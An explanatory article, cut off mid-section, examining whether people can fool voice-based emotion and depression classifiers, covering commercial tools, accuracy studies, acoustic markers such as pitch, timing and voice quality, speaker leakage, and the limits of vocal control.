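# Can speakers fool voice-based emotion and depression classifiers by controlling their own voice?

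## What voice classifiers do and why speakers may want to change the result

Voice-based emotion and depression classifiers estimate a person's mental state from a recording of speech. Some analyse only the sound, such as pitch, loudness, pauses and finer properties of the voice. Others also transcribe and analyse the words. Speech emotion recognition (SER) software assigns an emotion label or score, such as "angry" or "calm", to a recording. Depression tools, which their makers often describe in terms of "vocal biomarkers", estimate whether the speaker is depressed or how severely. Companies offer such software to clinics, health plans, call centres and carmakers.

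People can control much of how they sound, such as by slowing down for a non-native speaker or putting on a cheerful voice for a customer. Whether they can change a classifier's result this way depends partly on what the software measures and what threshold it uses.

### From recording to result

The software needs clean speech from one person, so on a telephone call it has to work out who spoke when (diarization) and discard the other party's speech. In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) ran a tool from the company Ellipsis Health on recorded calls between health plan members and their case managers. Software isolated the member's speech and removed names and medical details. Annotators then marked the passages where the case manager had read out a depression questionnaire, and the team masked them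 because the answers would have revealed how depressed the member was.

Next the software turns sound into numbers. The older method uses acoustic features, each of them a number computed from the sound of speech:

- Fundamental frequency (F0) is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, in hertz. Listeners hear it as pitch.
- Speaking rate counts syllables per second with pauses included, and articulation rate leaves the pauses out.
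- Voice quality covers fine properties of vocal-fold vibration. Its usual measures are jitter (variation in cycle length), shimmer (variation in cycle strength) and the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which compares the regular part of the sound with the breathy or rough part.
- Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) are a short list of numbers that describes the shape of the sound spectrum in each brief slice of speech.

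For example, a smartphone app by Sonde Health uses jitter, shimmer, variation in pitch and energy, speech rate, pause duration and a few other measures to give a "mental fitness" score from 0 to 100, with 80 and above labelled "excellent" (Healio, 2024). Speakers who read that list know which features they could try to change.

The newer method replaces hand-chosen features with a speech embedding, a set of numbers that a pretrained neural network produces from audio. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026) describes a model of this type from Kintsugi, a Californian company. The model cuts a recording into 30-second pieces and feeds each to Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech and Kintsugi's team adapted to the new task. It then averages Whisper's output over time to get 768 numbers, none of which corresponds to a simple property such as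 pitch. A second branch of the model is trained to approximate, from the sound, the numbers that a language model derives from a transcript. A small network then turns both sets of numbers into one score for depression and one for anxiety.

The last step is to turn the score into a result by comparing it with thresholds. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) gives the thresholds for an earlier Kintsugi model, which scored speakers from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.5631 produced "Signs of Depression Detected", scores below 0.4449 produced "Signs of Depression Not Detected", and scores between the two produced "Further Evaluation Recommended". Someone with a score of 0.60 would have to lower it by about 0.04 to get "Further Evaluation Recommended" and by nearly 0.16 to get a negative result. A change of voice can therefore change the score without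 changing the result.

### Where the labels come from

A classifier learns from labelled recordings. For depression, the label usually comes from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often nine symptoms have troubled a person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27, and the common cut-off for moderate to severe depression is 10. (The PHQ-8 omits the question about suicidal thoughts.) A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict questionnaire results, which are related to a diagnosis but aren't one. Some studies use diagnoses instead. *Using Speech to Develop Multivariable Prediction Models* (2026), a study of depression and anxiety in pregnancy, used diagnoses from structured clinical interviews.

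Emotion labels are different. In acted collections, a performer speaks a sentence as if angry or sad, and the label is the emotion the performer was told to portray. In others, listeners hear a clip and choose the emotion that fits. Neither method establishes what the speaker felt. If a miserable person sounds cheerful and the software outputs "happy", the output matches the label listeners would give. Whether the speaker has fooled the software depends on whether the buyer wanted to know how the person sounded or felt.

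People can also shade their answers to questionnaires. Karlin and colleagues examined 42 recordings in which the model's estimate and the questionnaire differed by at least two severity categories. Therapists who knew neither result rated the calls, and their ratings matched the model's twice as often as the questionnaire's. Karlin and colleagues infer that speech analysis may be less open to conscious or unconscious bias than self-report, but 42 calls is a small sample for that conclusion. The therapists also heard the same voices as the model, so a speaker who managed to sound well would probably have misled both, and nobody in the study was asked to hide anything.

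### Accuracy when nobody tries to fool the software

A screening tool's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it doesn't flag. Moving the threshold for flagging someone raises one and lowers the other. Researchers therefore also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

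Mazur and colleagues recruited 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada through social media and had them answer the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds. The team trained the model on 10,442 of them and tested it on the other 4,456, but excluded 920 test speakers (about 20%) from the accuracy calculation because their results were uncertain. For the rest, sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity was 73.5%. When the excluded speakers are counted, a little under 60% of the test group got a definite, correct answer. Sensitivity was lower for men (59.3%) than for women (74.0%). Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it.

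The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common depression is. Just over 45% of the volunteers scored above the cut-off, whereas Mazur and colleagues put the rate of major depressive episodes in the United States at 8.6%. If the tool performed equally well on 1,000 people at that lower rate, it would flag about 61 of the 86 who were depressed and about 242 of the 914 who were not, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

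Other recent systems report similar results. In *A multimodal Bayesian network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction*, Norbury, Fairs and colleagues (2026) at the London company thymia had people read aloud and then talk about their recent mood. They worked with 30,135 speakers in all and kept a separate group for the final test.

| Study | Final test for depression | What the model uses | Sensitivity / specificity | AUC |
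|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur and colleagues | 3,536 speakers, after 920 uncertain results | Sound | 71.3% / 73.5% | Not reported |
| Karlin and colleagues | 671 calls | Sound and words | 72% / 72% | 0.81 |
| Abramenko and colleagues | 5,353 speakers | Sound | 71.1% / 71.1% | 0.79 |
| Norbury and colleagues | 1,489 speakers | Sound, timing and words | Not reported | 0.84 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Abramenko and colleagues, for instance, averaged over two severity cut-offs, and their model had no uncertain band. Their dataset was also the largest with a sensitivity figure, at 863 hours of speech from about 34,000 people, yet the model still got nearly three in ten judgements wrong. Other results vary more widely. *Can a simple voice note help detect depression before symptoms worsen?* (Rai, 2026) reports 60 to 78% accuracy among 423 volunteers at a Delhi hospital, where the model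 also used clinical data, and up to 92% for women in a Brazilian study of WhatsApp messages.

To estimate how much of this performance comes from the voice, Abramenko and colleagues cloned the voices in 590 test recordings and had every clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. Sensitivity and specificity fell from 70.3% to 61.9%, where chance is 50%. A passage from *1984* gave 61.8%. The model had not been trained on synthetic speech or novels read aloud, which may account for part of the drop. Still, a version that used only transcripts reached 68.3%, so the words provide a good deal of evidence that speakers don't alter when they change only their voice.

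In the same paper, the model's depression and anxiety scores correlate at 0.999, far more closely than the questionnaire totals they are meant to predict (0.846). In practice, the two scores measure the same thing, perhaps something like general distress, so a speaker who shifted one would also shift the other.

In these studies, speakers had little to gain from deception. Mazur's volunteers were anonymous and received five dollars regardless of how they sounded. The health-plan members had agreed to be recorded for quality and training, and the recordings were analyzed later. The accuracy figures are therefore a baseline for cooperative or unsuspecting speakers.

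### What has become of the products

Kintsugi no longer operates commercially. It spent years seeking permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no approved predecessor. *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, Kintsugi's slides on the FDA's website, lists four preparatory meetings between 2022 and 2025 and gives an indeterminate rate of 35%, compared with 20% in the published evaluation. The slides refer to a De Novo submission, but according to *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (February 2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, the company never filed one. Neither source records a clearance.

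The founder, Grace Chang, announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that the company was closing and releasing its core work. Anyone can now download the depression model. To help others tune thresholds, a companion dataset, *dam-dataset*, has the model's scores and questionnaire answers for thousands of recordings, but not the audio.

Other firms operate without advertising a clearance. According to Speechmatics and thymia's *AI can now understand health signals from 15 seconds of your voice* (2026), thymia is still seeking medical-device approval, but its technology is already used in the car industry and has uses in contact centres and telecoms. In Utah, Canary Speech launched a free 45-second check-in for consumers in April and noted that voice analysis does not replace a clinical diagnosis (Canary Speech, 2026). By June, its real-time product was available in video appointments through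 Zoom's app marketplace (Canary Speech, 2026).

### Who might change their voice, and why

The obvious case is a patient who wants to hide their depression. Stigma already leads people to play down symptoms on questionnaires, and someone who fears losing a job or a professional licence has a further reason to sound well. Insurance may be another reason. Pennic (2024), in *New Study Shows Promise for Voice-Based Mental Health Monitoring*, reported that life insurers' health apps already included Sonde's score, and a user might worry, rightly or wrongly, about where a bad score ends up.

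A person claiming disability benefits may instead want to be classified as ill. A patient who really is ill may want the same result and fear that a tool with 71% sensitivity will miss the illness. Healthy people also have a reason to influence their score, because such a tool would raise many false alarms in the general population. Some users object to the measurement itself and would be content with a meaningless score.

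Speakers can deliberately try to change the result only if they know the software is running. Kintsugi advertised its tool as "invisible to the patient", working in the background of an ordinary appointment. A patient who doesn't know about the classifier can't prepare for it, but may still try to sound better than they feel when talking to the doctor.

Call-centre workers, many of whom mask their feelings as part of the job, have the clearest incentive to change the result if software scores their tone. In the European Union, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines from the same month, the exception is narrow and does not allow employers to look for burnout or depression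 among staff. A call centre that tracks its employees' anger also breaches the ban under the guidelines, but using the same software on customers falls outside this particular ban. The Act classes fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, so the ban does not cover systems that detect drowsiness in drivers.

### Four distinctions

The word "fool" covers several different acts, and evidence about one of them may say little about another.

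Speakers may try to conceal a state they are in or feign one they are not in. We can learn little about concealment from successful feigning, because a healthy actor imitating depression has full control of his voice, while a depressed patient may lack the energy to sound lively for long. If they succeed, concealment lowers a classifier's sensitivity by causing missed cases, and feigning lowers its specificity by causing false positives.

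What speakers know about the classifier matters as much as the direction in which they want to shift its result. A naive speaker relies on a general idea of how sad or happy people talk. An informed speaker knows which features the classifier uses, or can try it repeatedly and see its output. Since Kintsugi released its model, anyone who can run it at home can practice this way, although practice on one model may not carry over to a competitor's.

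Unaided vocal control is deliberate change of one's voice without software or a device. It is limited to feasible changes, meaning changes in acoustic features that a speaker can produce and sustain. Software doesn't have these limits. It can add an adversarial perturbation, a change to a recording computed to make a classifier err, often too small for listeners to notice. Computer scientists use the word "evasion" for any change of input that makes a trained classifier give the wrong output, so the term covers both methods. An experiment that fools a classifier with edited recordings shows that the classifier has a weakness, but not that a speaker could exploit it through vocal control alone.

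Finally, systems differ in how long they listen. A speaker has to control their voice for only 45 seconds in a 45-second check-in, but a phone app or a car can listen for weeks, including when the speaker is tired or has forgotten about it. Sonde's four-week study of 104 outpatients used a risk ratio to compare how often elevated symptoms occurred in groups separated by the score. The ratio rose from 1.53 for a single 30-second sample to 2.00 with continued observation. Repeated samples made the score more informative in this study, where people weren't pretending, and would also give a speaker who was pretending more chances to slip.

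## How depression and emotion show up in acoustic measurements

To change a classifier's result, a speaker has to change the measurements that the software computes from the sound. Depression and emotion can change the same measurements because they can affect breathing, fine control of the muscles in the throat and mouth, and the concentration needed to find the next word.

### How the body makes speech

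Phoneticians describe speech as a sound source shaped by a filter. For vowels and other voiced sounds, the source is the vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx. Air from the lungs pushes them apart and they close again, roughly 80 to 250 times a second in most adults. The resulting buzz has energy at that rate, called the fundamental frequency (F0), and at its multiples, called harmonics. A voice with an F0 of 200 Hz also has energy at 400, 600 and 800 Hz, and so on.

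The filter is the vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips. A simple model treats it as a tube closed at the larynx and open at the lips. Such a tube resonates at odd multiples of c/4L, where c is the speed of sound and L is the tube's length. With a length of 17.5 cm and a speed of 350 metres per second, the first three resonances are at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. The tract's resonances are called formants, and they strengthen the harmonics near them. Moving the tongue, jaw and lips shifts the formants, which is how a singer can change from "ee" to "ah" on the same note.

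Ciccarelli, Quatieri and Ghosh, in *Neurophysiological Vocal Source Modeling for Biomarkers of Disease*, divide the usual speech markers into source, filter, prosodic and linguistic cues. Prosody covers the melody, timing and loudness of speech.

Researchers have proposed several ways for a mental state to affect these cues. Many depressed people move more slowly, a symptom called psychomotor retardation. *Glottal Source Features for Automatic Speech-Based Depression Assessment* (Simantiraki, Charonyktakis and colleagues, 2017) links this symptom to slower speech, impaired articulation and changes in both the source and the filter. Altered tension in the muscles of the larynx may affect how fully the vocal folds close. Slowed thinking may lengthen pauses. Arousal, the body's level of activation, affects how hard a person pushes air through the larynx, which changes loudness and pitch. Researchers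 mostly infer these causes from recordings and symptom ratings rather than by measuring the muscles, so it is often unclear which of them explains a given change in the voice.

### Which features change with depression

*Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies, 56 of them on depression. The table shows how many of the 68 studies examined each feature and the direction of change the review reports for depression.

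| Feature | Studies that examined it | Usual direction in depression |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 19 | Slower |
| Pauses | 27 | Longer or more frequent |
| Pitch (F0) | 47 | Lower on average, or less varied |
| Loudness | 38 | Quieter |
| Jitter | 24 | Variable, often higher |
| Shimmer | 23 | Variable, often higher |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | 23 | Variable, often lower |
| Formants | 28 | Variable |
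| MFCCs | 37 | No consistent direction |
| Embeddings and other technical features | 56 | None that a person could interpret |

The counts don't show how many studies found the direction in the last column, and the review neither pooled the results nor rated the studies' quality. Still, features a listener could describe in ordinary words changed in fairly consistent directions across countries and types of recording. MFCCs often helped classifiers reach high accuracy within a single dataset, but no general rule links higher or lower values to depression. A speaker can try to pause less but has no comparable instruction to follow for changing an MFCC.

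### Pitch

Software finds the fundamental frequency (F0) by measuring how often the sound wave repeats. If one cycle takes 5 milliseconds, F0 is 1 ÷ 0.005, or 200 Hz. The program averages F0 over the voiced parts of a recording and uses the standard deviation to measure pitch variation. Many programs first convert hertz to semitones with the formula 12 × log₂(F0 ÷ reference), because listeners hear pitch differences as ratios between frequencies. A rise from 100 to 110 Hz and a rise from 200 to 220 Hz are both 1.65 semitones.

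The evidence that depression lowers average pitch (F0) is weaker than the table suggests. *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* (Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues, 2026) had only six studies to pool. Average F0 was 1.82 Hz lower in the depressed groups, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.56).

*Using voice analysis as an early indicator of risk for depression* (Scherer, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) found a larger difference in pitch among 363 people aged 16 to 21 who described an emotional event to a phone app. Those at or above the PHQ-8 cut-off averaged 184 Hz, compared with 196 Hz for the rest, in an analysis that adjusted for anxiety, well-being, gender and country. Scherer and colleagues suggest lower arousal as a cause. But 84% of participants were female, and 12 Hz is small compared with the usual difference between men's and women's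 voices.

Researchers disagree more sharply about pitch variation. Clinicians have long described depressed speech as monotonous, and comparisons of patients with healthy people often support them. Such comparisons may partly reflect other differences between the groups, so following the same patients as they recover is a better test. *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity* (Wadle, Ebner-Priemer and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2007 study in which James Mundt's team followed 35 patients over six weeks of treatment. Patients who improved ended with higher and more varied pitch, faster speech and shorter pauses than at the start, while those who didn't improve showed none of these changes.

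Quatieri and Malyska (2012), in *Vocal-Source Biomarkers for Depression*, reanalysed recordings of the same 35 people and got the opposite result for pitch variation, which tended to be greater when depression was more severe. They suggest this may be because they used free conversation, whereas Mundt's team used reading aloud. They also report that Mundt's team found no significant correlation between pitch variance and severity. This makes the original finding look less secure, though it is compatible with Wadle's account, since a change among patients who improved is a different calculation from a correlation across all sessions.

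Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Vocal Acoustic Biomarkers of Depression Severity and Treatment Response* (Mundt, Vogel and colleagues, 2012) reports on a four-week placebo-controlled trial of 105 adults with major depression. As in the earlier work, patients who benefited from treatment spoke faster, paused less and had higher pitch, but according to Wadle, the team did not assess pitch variation.

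Wadle and colleagues studied hospital patients undergoing sleep deprivation therapy. Patients stay awake for about 36 hours, which can lift depression quickly, though the effect usually fades after they sleep. The patients recorded short videos about how they felt, two or three times a day, for up to 26 days. In 716 recordings from 22 patients, pitch varied more when symptoms were worse, as Quatieri and Malyska had found in conversational speech.

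The type of speech may therefore matter. Uy and colleagues cite a study in which the content of a reading passage itself introduced pitch variation, which makes pitch harder to interpret as a sign of mood. Given the disagreement about pitch, someone who uses livelier intonation to sound well might lower the score from one classifier and raise it from another, depending on the recordings each was trained on.

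### Timing

Speech timing has three basic measures:

- Speaking rate = syllables ÷ (phonation time + pause time)
- Articulation rate = syllables ÷ phonation time
- Pause share = pause time ÷ (phonation time + pause time)

Phonation time here means the time spent producing speech. Suppose a person reads a 150-syllable passage with 30 seconds of phonation and 10 seconds of pauses, then again with only 5 seconds of pauses.

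| Measure | First reading | With pauses halved |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate (syllables per second) | 3.75 | 4.29 |
| Articulation rate (syllables per second) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Pause share | 25% | 14% |

A reader who deliberately pauses less raises their speaking rate and lowers their pause share, but doesn't change their articulation rate, which excludes pauses. A classifier that uses speaking rate and pause share would register this one act as two changes towards a less depressed pattern. A classifier that uses only articulation rate would detect no change.

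In principle, the three measures could also help separate the causes of slow speech. Slow movements of the tongue and lips should lower the articulation rate, while slow thinking should mainly lengthen the pauses. Wadle and colleagues cite a further analysis of Mundt's 2007 recordings in which slower speech was associated with higher depression scores, and especially with higher ratings for psychomotor retardation. This fits the movement explanation, although slow thinking may also raise those ratings.

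Timing is among the more consistent signs of depression. Wadle and colleagues found longer pauses and slower speech when their patients felt worse, which agrees with both of Mundt's studies. But when they put pitch variation, pauses and speech rate into one statistical model, speech rate was no longer associated with depression severity. Patients who paused more also produced fewer words per second, so the two measures carried much the same information.

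The associations were also small, with each feature alone accounting for about 1% or less of the variation in symptom scores. In Mundt's larger trial, even patients who didn't benefit from treatment spoke faster by the end, though they sped up less than those who did benefit. Some of the change may therefore come from getting used to the task.

Programs also define the same feature differently. Wadle's team approximated pauses by the average length of stretches without vocal-fold vibration, which can include consonants such as "s" and "t" as well as silence. They measured speech rate in words, not syllables. A speaker who knows that a product measures pauses still doesn't know exactly what it counts as a pause.

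Speech timing also depends on the other person in the conversation. In a study of clinical interviews that Wadle and colleagues describe, both patients and interviewers left shorter gaps between turns when the patient was less depressed. Pitch variation changed in the interviewers but not in the patients.

### Loudness

A program estimates loudness from the energy of the sound wave, calculated by squaring the samples and averaging them. It usually converts the result to decibels as 10 × log₁₀(energy ÷ reference energy). Quiet speech in depression may come from low arousal and lack of energy, which reduce the effort a person puts into speaking.

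Loudness had the strongest association with depression severity in Wadle's study. A recording one standard deviation louder went with a symptom score 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the associations for pitch variation, pauses and speech rate were between 0.10 and 0.14 in size. Uy and colleagues cite work that found depression severity was linked to loudness and speaking rate across several languages and countries. But Quatieri and Malyska found no significant correlation between average energy and severity in Mundt's first group of patients.

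Recording conditions may explain part of this disagreement. In open air, doubling the distance between mouth and microphone lowers the level by about 6 decibels, and many phones adjust the volume automatically, so a program can't always distinguish a quiet speaker from one who is far from the phone.

### Voice quality

Even on a steady vowel, the vocal folds don't repeat exactly the same cycle. Quatieri and Malyska computed jitter and shimmer as percentages:

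- Jitter = 100 × (average difference in length between neighbouring cycles) ÷ (average cycle length)
- Shimmer = 100 × (average difference in amplitude between neighbouring cycles) ÷ (average amplitude)

For example, four consecutive cycles of 5.00, 5.05, 4.98 and 5.03 milliseconds differ by 0.05, 0.07 and 0.05 milliseconds. The average difference is about 0.057 milliseconds and the average length is 5.015 milliseconds, so jitter is 1.1%.

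The harmonics-to-noise ratio is 10 × log₁₀(harmonic energy ÷ noise energy). Breathy speech has a low ratio because air leaks between the vocal folds and adds hissing noise.

One patient in the reanalysis showed large changes between the first day and day 42. Shimmer on the vowel "ee" fell from 16.8% to 5.8% and jitter from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the harmonics-to-noise ratio rose from 13.5 to 34.2 decibels. That rise means the regular part of the sound went from having about 22 times as much energy as the noise to about 2,600 times as much.

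Across the whole group, the relationships were far weaker. Shimmer and breathiness rose with depression severity and psychomotor retardation, but the paper's significant correlations were only around 0.10 to 0.20 in size, which corresponds to 1 to 4% of the variation. Jitter correlated significantly with only one of the depression scores. Quatieri and Malyska suggest that depression makes control of the larynx less precise and may reduce muscle tension there, so the vocal folds close less completely.

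Scherer and colleagues interpret their own recordings in nearly the opposite way. The young people at higher risk had a smaller difference in strength between the first two harmonics, which usually indicates tighter vocal folds and a creakier voice. One paper studied patients in treatment and the other studied young people without a current diagnosis, and they used different measures. Both may be right about the people they studied, but together they don't support a single account of how depression affects the larynx.

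These measures also depend on the speaking task. Quatieri and Malyska took them from separately recorded vowels because the measures are most accurate during steady voicing. Many commercial tools instead analyse ordinary speech, in which pitch and loudness constantly change.

### Formants and MFCCs

Programs commonly estimate formants with linear prediction, which models each sample of the sound wave as a weighted sum of the samples just before it. The weights describe the filter, and the peaks in its response are the formants. Running the filter in reverse removes its effect and leaves an estimate of the source. Quatieri and Malyska did this to see whether changes in energy came from the larynx.

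If the tongue moves slowly or with little effort, it may not reach its target before the next sound begins. Phoneticians call this undershoot, and it makes vowels less distinct. Močnik, Rehberger and colleagues (2025) combined 24 earlier reviews in *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders* and reported that the second formant falls in depression and rises in mania. Uy and colleagues describe formant results as variable, perhaps because formants depend so much on the vowel.

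Some researchers analyse how formants move together, on the theory that depression disturbs the coordination of the tongue, jaw and lips. *Detecting Depression using Vocal, Facial and Semantic Communication Cues* describes both formant correlations and the durations of individual speech sounds as very effective in earlier classifiers.

MFCCs also describe the filter, but less directly. The program cuts speech into slices of about 25 milliseconds and measures the energy in each slice at different frequencies. It groups the frequencies into bands that are narrower at low frequencies and wider at high ones, roughly as human hearing does, and takes the logarithm of each band's energy. For J bands with energies E₁ to E_J, the kth coefficient is the sum, over all bands j, of log(E_j) × cos(πk(j − ½) ÷ J).

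The first coefficient compares low frequencies with high ones, and the second compares the middle bands with those at the two ends. Later coefficients capture finer variation across the bands. Because every coefficient is calculated from all the bands, moving the tongue changes many coefficients at once.

Scherer and colleagues found higher values of the second and fourth coefficients in young people at higher risk. They link the higher second coefficient to weaker energy between 2,000 and 3,000 Hz, which an earlier study had also reported, and interpret it as reduced vocal effort. They found the fourth coefficient hard to explain phonetically and suggest that it might reflect differences in the words people used. A classifier using the features that differed between the groups was right for 63.9% of participants in cross-validation, which involves repeatedly holding back part of the data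 for testing. The researchers call this result somewhat better than chance.

Some studies report much higher figures, such as one of Mandarin speakers, cited by Uy and colleagues, that reached 94.8% accuracy using voice-quality features and a compact summary of MFCCs. However, only two of the 68 studies Uy and colleagues reviewed tested their results on an independent sample or another dataset, and 60 relied entirely on repeated splits of their own data.

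### Emotions and other conditions with similar signs

Research on emotion uses most of the same features. *Fast and accurate assessment of depression based on voice acoustic features* summarises earlier findings that positive emotions made voices higher, louder and faster, while negative emotions made them quieter and slower, with longer pauses. This pattern fits joy and sadness but not always anger, since angry people often shout. Uy and colleagues cite another exception, a study in which male students' average F0 rose during examination stress.

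Arousal helps explain these exceptions. Anger, fear and excitement all activate the body, whereas sadness usually doesn't, so loudness and pitch may be better indicators of arousal than of whether someone feels good or bad. An SER program that relied mainly on these features could confuse an excited speaker with an angry one.

Depression shares many of its vocal signs with other conditions. Močnik and colleagues report monotonous speech in anxiety, and slower speech with more or longer pauses in both post-traumatic stress disorder and borderline personality disorder. Mania tends to raise pitch. Uy and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished depression from schizophrenia but did poorly at distinguishing it from bipolar disorder in patients whose mood was stable at the time. Wadle's team found similar overlap within their patients, as no speech feature was specific to one mood measure.

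A classifier trained only on depressed and healthy people cannot learn these differences. It might flag someone who is exhausted, or someone imitating exhaustion, as depressed.

### Recognising depression or recognising the speaker

Embeddings are even harder to interpret because a pretrained network may encode a speaker's sex, age, accent and identity along with any signs of illness. In a study cited by Uy and colleagues, the largest differences between speech embeddings reflected the speakers' sex and identity, not depression.

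A classifier can exploit such information if recordings of the same person appear in both the training and the test data, a fault researchers call speaker leakage. Suppose a depressed woman gives an interview and a classifier trains on half of it. The classifier can then label the other half correctly by recognising her voice, without learning anything about depression in general.

*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters when the same speakers appear in both the training and test data. The study used DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of interviews with 189 people, 56 of whom scored at or above the PHQ-8 cut-off. The researchers set aside 38 speakers and used half of each one's speech to build a test set of 714 segments. They then trained each model twice, each time on 5,117 segments. In the first version, all the training segments came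 from the other 151 people. In the second, 714 of them came from the unused halves of the test speakers' interviews. The test set and the amount of training data stayed the same, so only the overlap in speakers changed.

The models were built on wav2vec 2.0 and XLS-R, two networks pretrained on large amounts of speech. The table gives results for versions the team trained further on the interviews. Random guessing would identify the speaker 2.63% of the time.

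| Model | Depression accuracy, new speakers | Depression accuracy, overlapping speakers | Speaker identification, overlapping speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| wav2vec 2.0, trained to suppress identity | 62.36% | 94.78% | 67.25% |
| wav2vec 2.0, using all its layers | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| XLS-R with acoustic features | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |

The first model lost nearly all of its apparent skill when tested on new speakers. Its score of 58.74% may be only about four percentage points better than giving every segment the same answer. A version of the XLS-R model in the same paper scored exactly 54.76% under both conditions, and its other accuracy measure also matches what constant guessing would produce.

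The comparison between training sets is stronger evidence than the comparison between models. The XLS-R models recognised speakers poorly and detected depression only moderately well, but they may have been weaker models overall. A version of wav2vec 2.0 without further training identified the speaker for 95.94% of segments but reached only 76.75% for depression, so recognising speakers well doesn't guarantee a high score for depression. Because each participant gave only one interview, the models may have recognised the room, the microphone or the person's mood that day as well as the voice, and none of these is a general sign of depression.

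The vocal characteristics that distinguish speakers also carry information about depression, even when testing is sound. In *Manifestation of depression in speech overlaps with characteristics used to represent and recognize speaker identity*, Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023) tested embeddings from networks trained only to tell speakers apart. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data, so leakage could not raise the scores. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would be 50% for guessing. Standard acoustic features alone reached 56% on DAIC-WOZ and 54% on Vocal Mind, a second collection with 514 people. Adding the speaker embeddings raised these figures to 66% and 64%.

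Sex and age alone predicted depression much less well than the embeddings did, so the embeddings' accuracy didn't come only from reflecting a speaker's sex and age. Dumpala and colleagues also compared repeated recordings of 65 people. The more a person's depression score had changed between two recordings, the less alike the two embeddings were and the more mistakes the software made in recognising the speaker. Depression seems to alter some of the same properties that make a voice recognisable.

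Removing speaker identity from a model may therefore also remove evidence of depression. When Yeh and colleagues trained models to suppress identity, accuracy on new speakers rose by less than four points for one wav2vec model and fell by almost four for the version that used all its layers.

Leakage can't explain the accuracy of Kintsugi's earlier model, because Mazur's team tested it on new speakers, but leakage does complicate any experiment on whether speakers can fool a classifier. If researchers asked 100 depressed people from the training data to sound cheerful and the software still flagged 95 of them, it might have detected depression despite the acting, or it might only have recognised their voices. If it only recognised their voices, the result would give no reason to expect the software to detect depression in a new patient who also tried to sound cheerful.

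A successful deception is just as ambiguous. If a speaker changes their voice and the classifier switches from "depressed" to "not depressed", they may have hidden the signs of illness or may only have stopped sounding like their earlier recordings. Testing on new speakers removes this ambiguity, but if accuracy is then close to chance, many of the results are wrong before anyone alters their voice, so altering it may correct an error almost as often as it causes one.

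## How much control people have over each part of their voice

To change a classifier's result, a speaker must change the acoustic features it uses by a large enough amount. Speakers can change some features just by deciding to, such as how fast they talk, but others depend on fine muscle movements that people make without knowing how. Speakers also adjust their voices largely by ear, so their precision depends on the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change that listeners reliably detect. Software can use differences too small for people to hear.

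### Pitch level

People change pitch with small muscles in the larynx. One set lengthens the vocal folds and raises F0, and another shortens them and lowers it. Pushing air out harder also raises F0.

For *Volitional exaggeration of body size through fundamental and formant frequency modulation*, Pisanski, Mora and colleagues (2016) recorded 167 men and women, most of them students, in Canada, Cuba and Poland. Everyone said five vowels in their normal voice, then repeated them while trying to sound physically small and physically large. They received no other instructions.

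The average man in the study raised his pitch from about 122 Hz to 154 Hz when he tried to sound small. By the semitone formula given earlier, that is 12 × log₂(154 ÷ 122), or 4.0 semitones. The semitone figures in the table are changes from each sex's average normal pitch, about 122 Hz for men and 214 Hz for women.

| Attempt | Average change | In semitones | Largest individual change |
|---|---|---|---|
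| Men sounding small | +32 Hz | +4.0 | +345 Hz |
| Women sounding small | +25 Hz | +1.9 | +139 Hz |
| Men sounding large | −1 Hz | −0.1 | −43 Hz |
| Women sounding large | −9 Hz | −0.7 | −75 Hz |

Most people can raise their pitch much further than they can lower it, because they normally speak near the bottom of their range. Pisanski and colleagues point out that sopranos can exceed 1,200 Hz, while bass singers typically go down only to about 80 Hz. If a classifier treats low pitch as a sign of depression, a healthy person trying to seem depressed can change their pitch less than a depressed person trying to seem well.

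The averages probably understate what people can do, since nobody asked the speakers to aim for a particular pitch or go as far as they could. But single vowels are much easier to control than conversation. The man who raised his pitch by 345 Hz reached the range of a child's voice, and Pisanski and colleagues suspect that listeners would find such extremes abnormal.

The average rises in pitch are large compared with the differences linked to depression. The 12 Hz gap between the higher-risk young people and the others in Scherer's study is 1.1 semitones, and women trying to sound small raised their pitch by more than that without practice. The average drops, when people tried to sound large, were smaller than the gap. Earlier work cited by Pisanski and colleagues found that listeners need a difference of about 5%, or 0.8 semitones, to tell vowels apart by pitch, so the 12 Hz gap is only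 just wide enough to hear. The pooled difference of 1.82 Hz in the review by Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues is less than 1% of a 200 Hz voice, so a speaker could easily make a change of that size but probably wouldn't hear it.

### Automatic corrections to pitch

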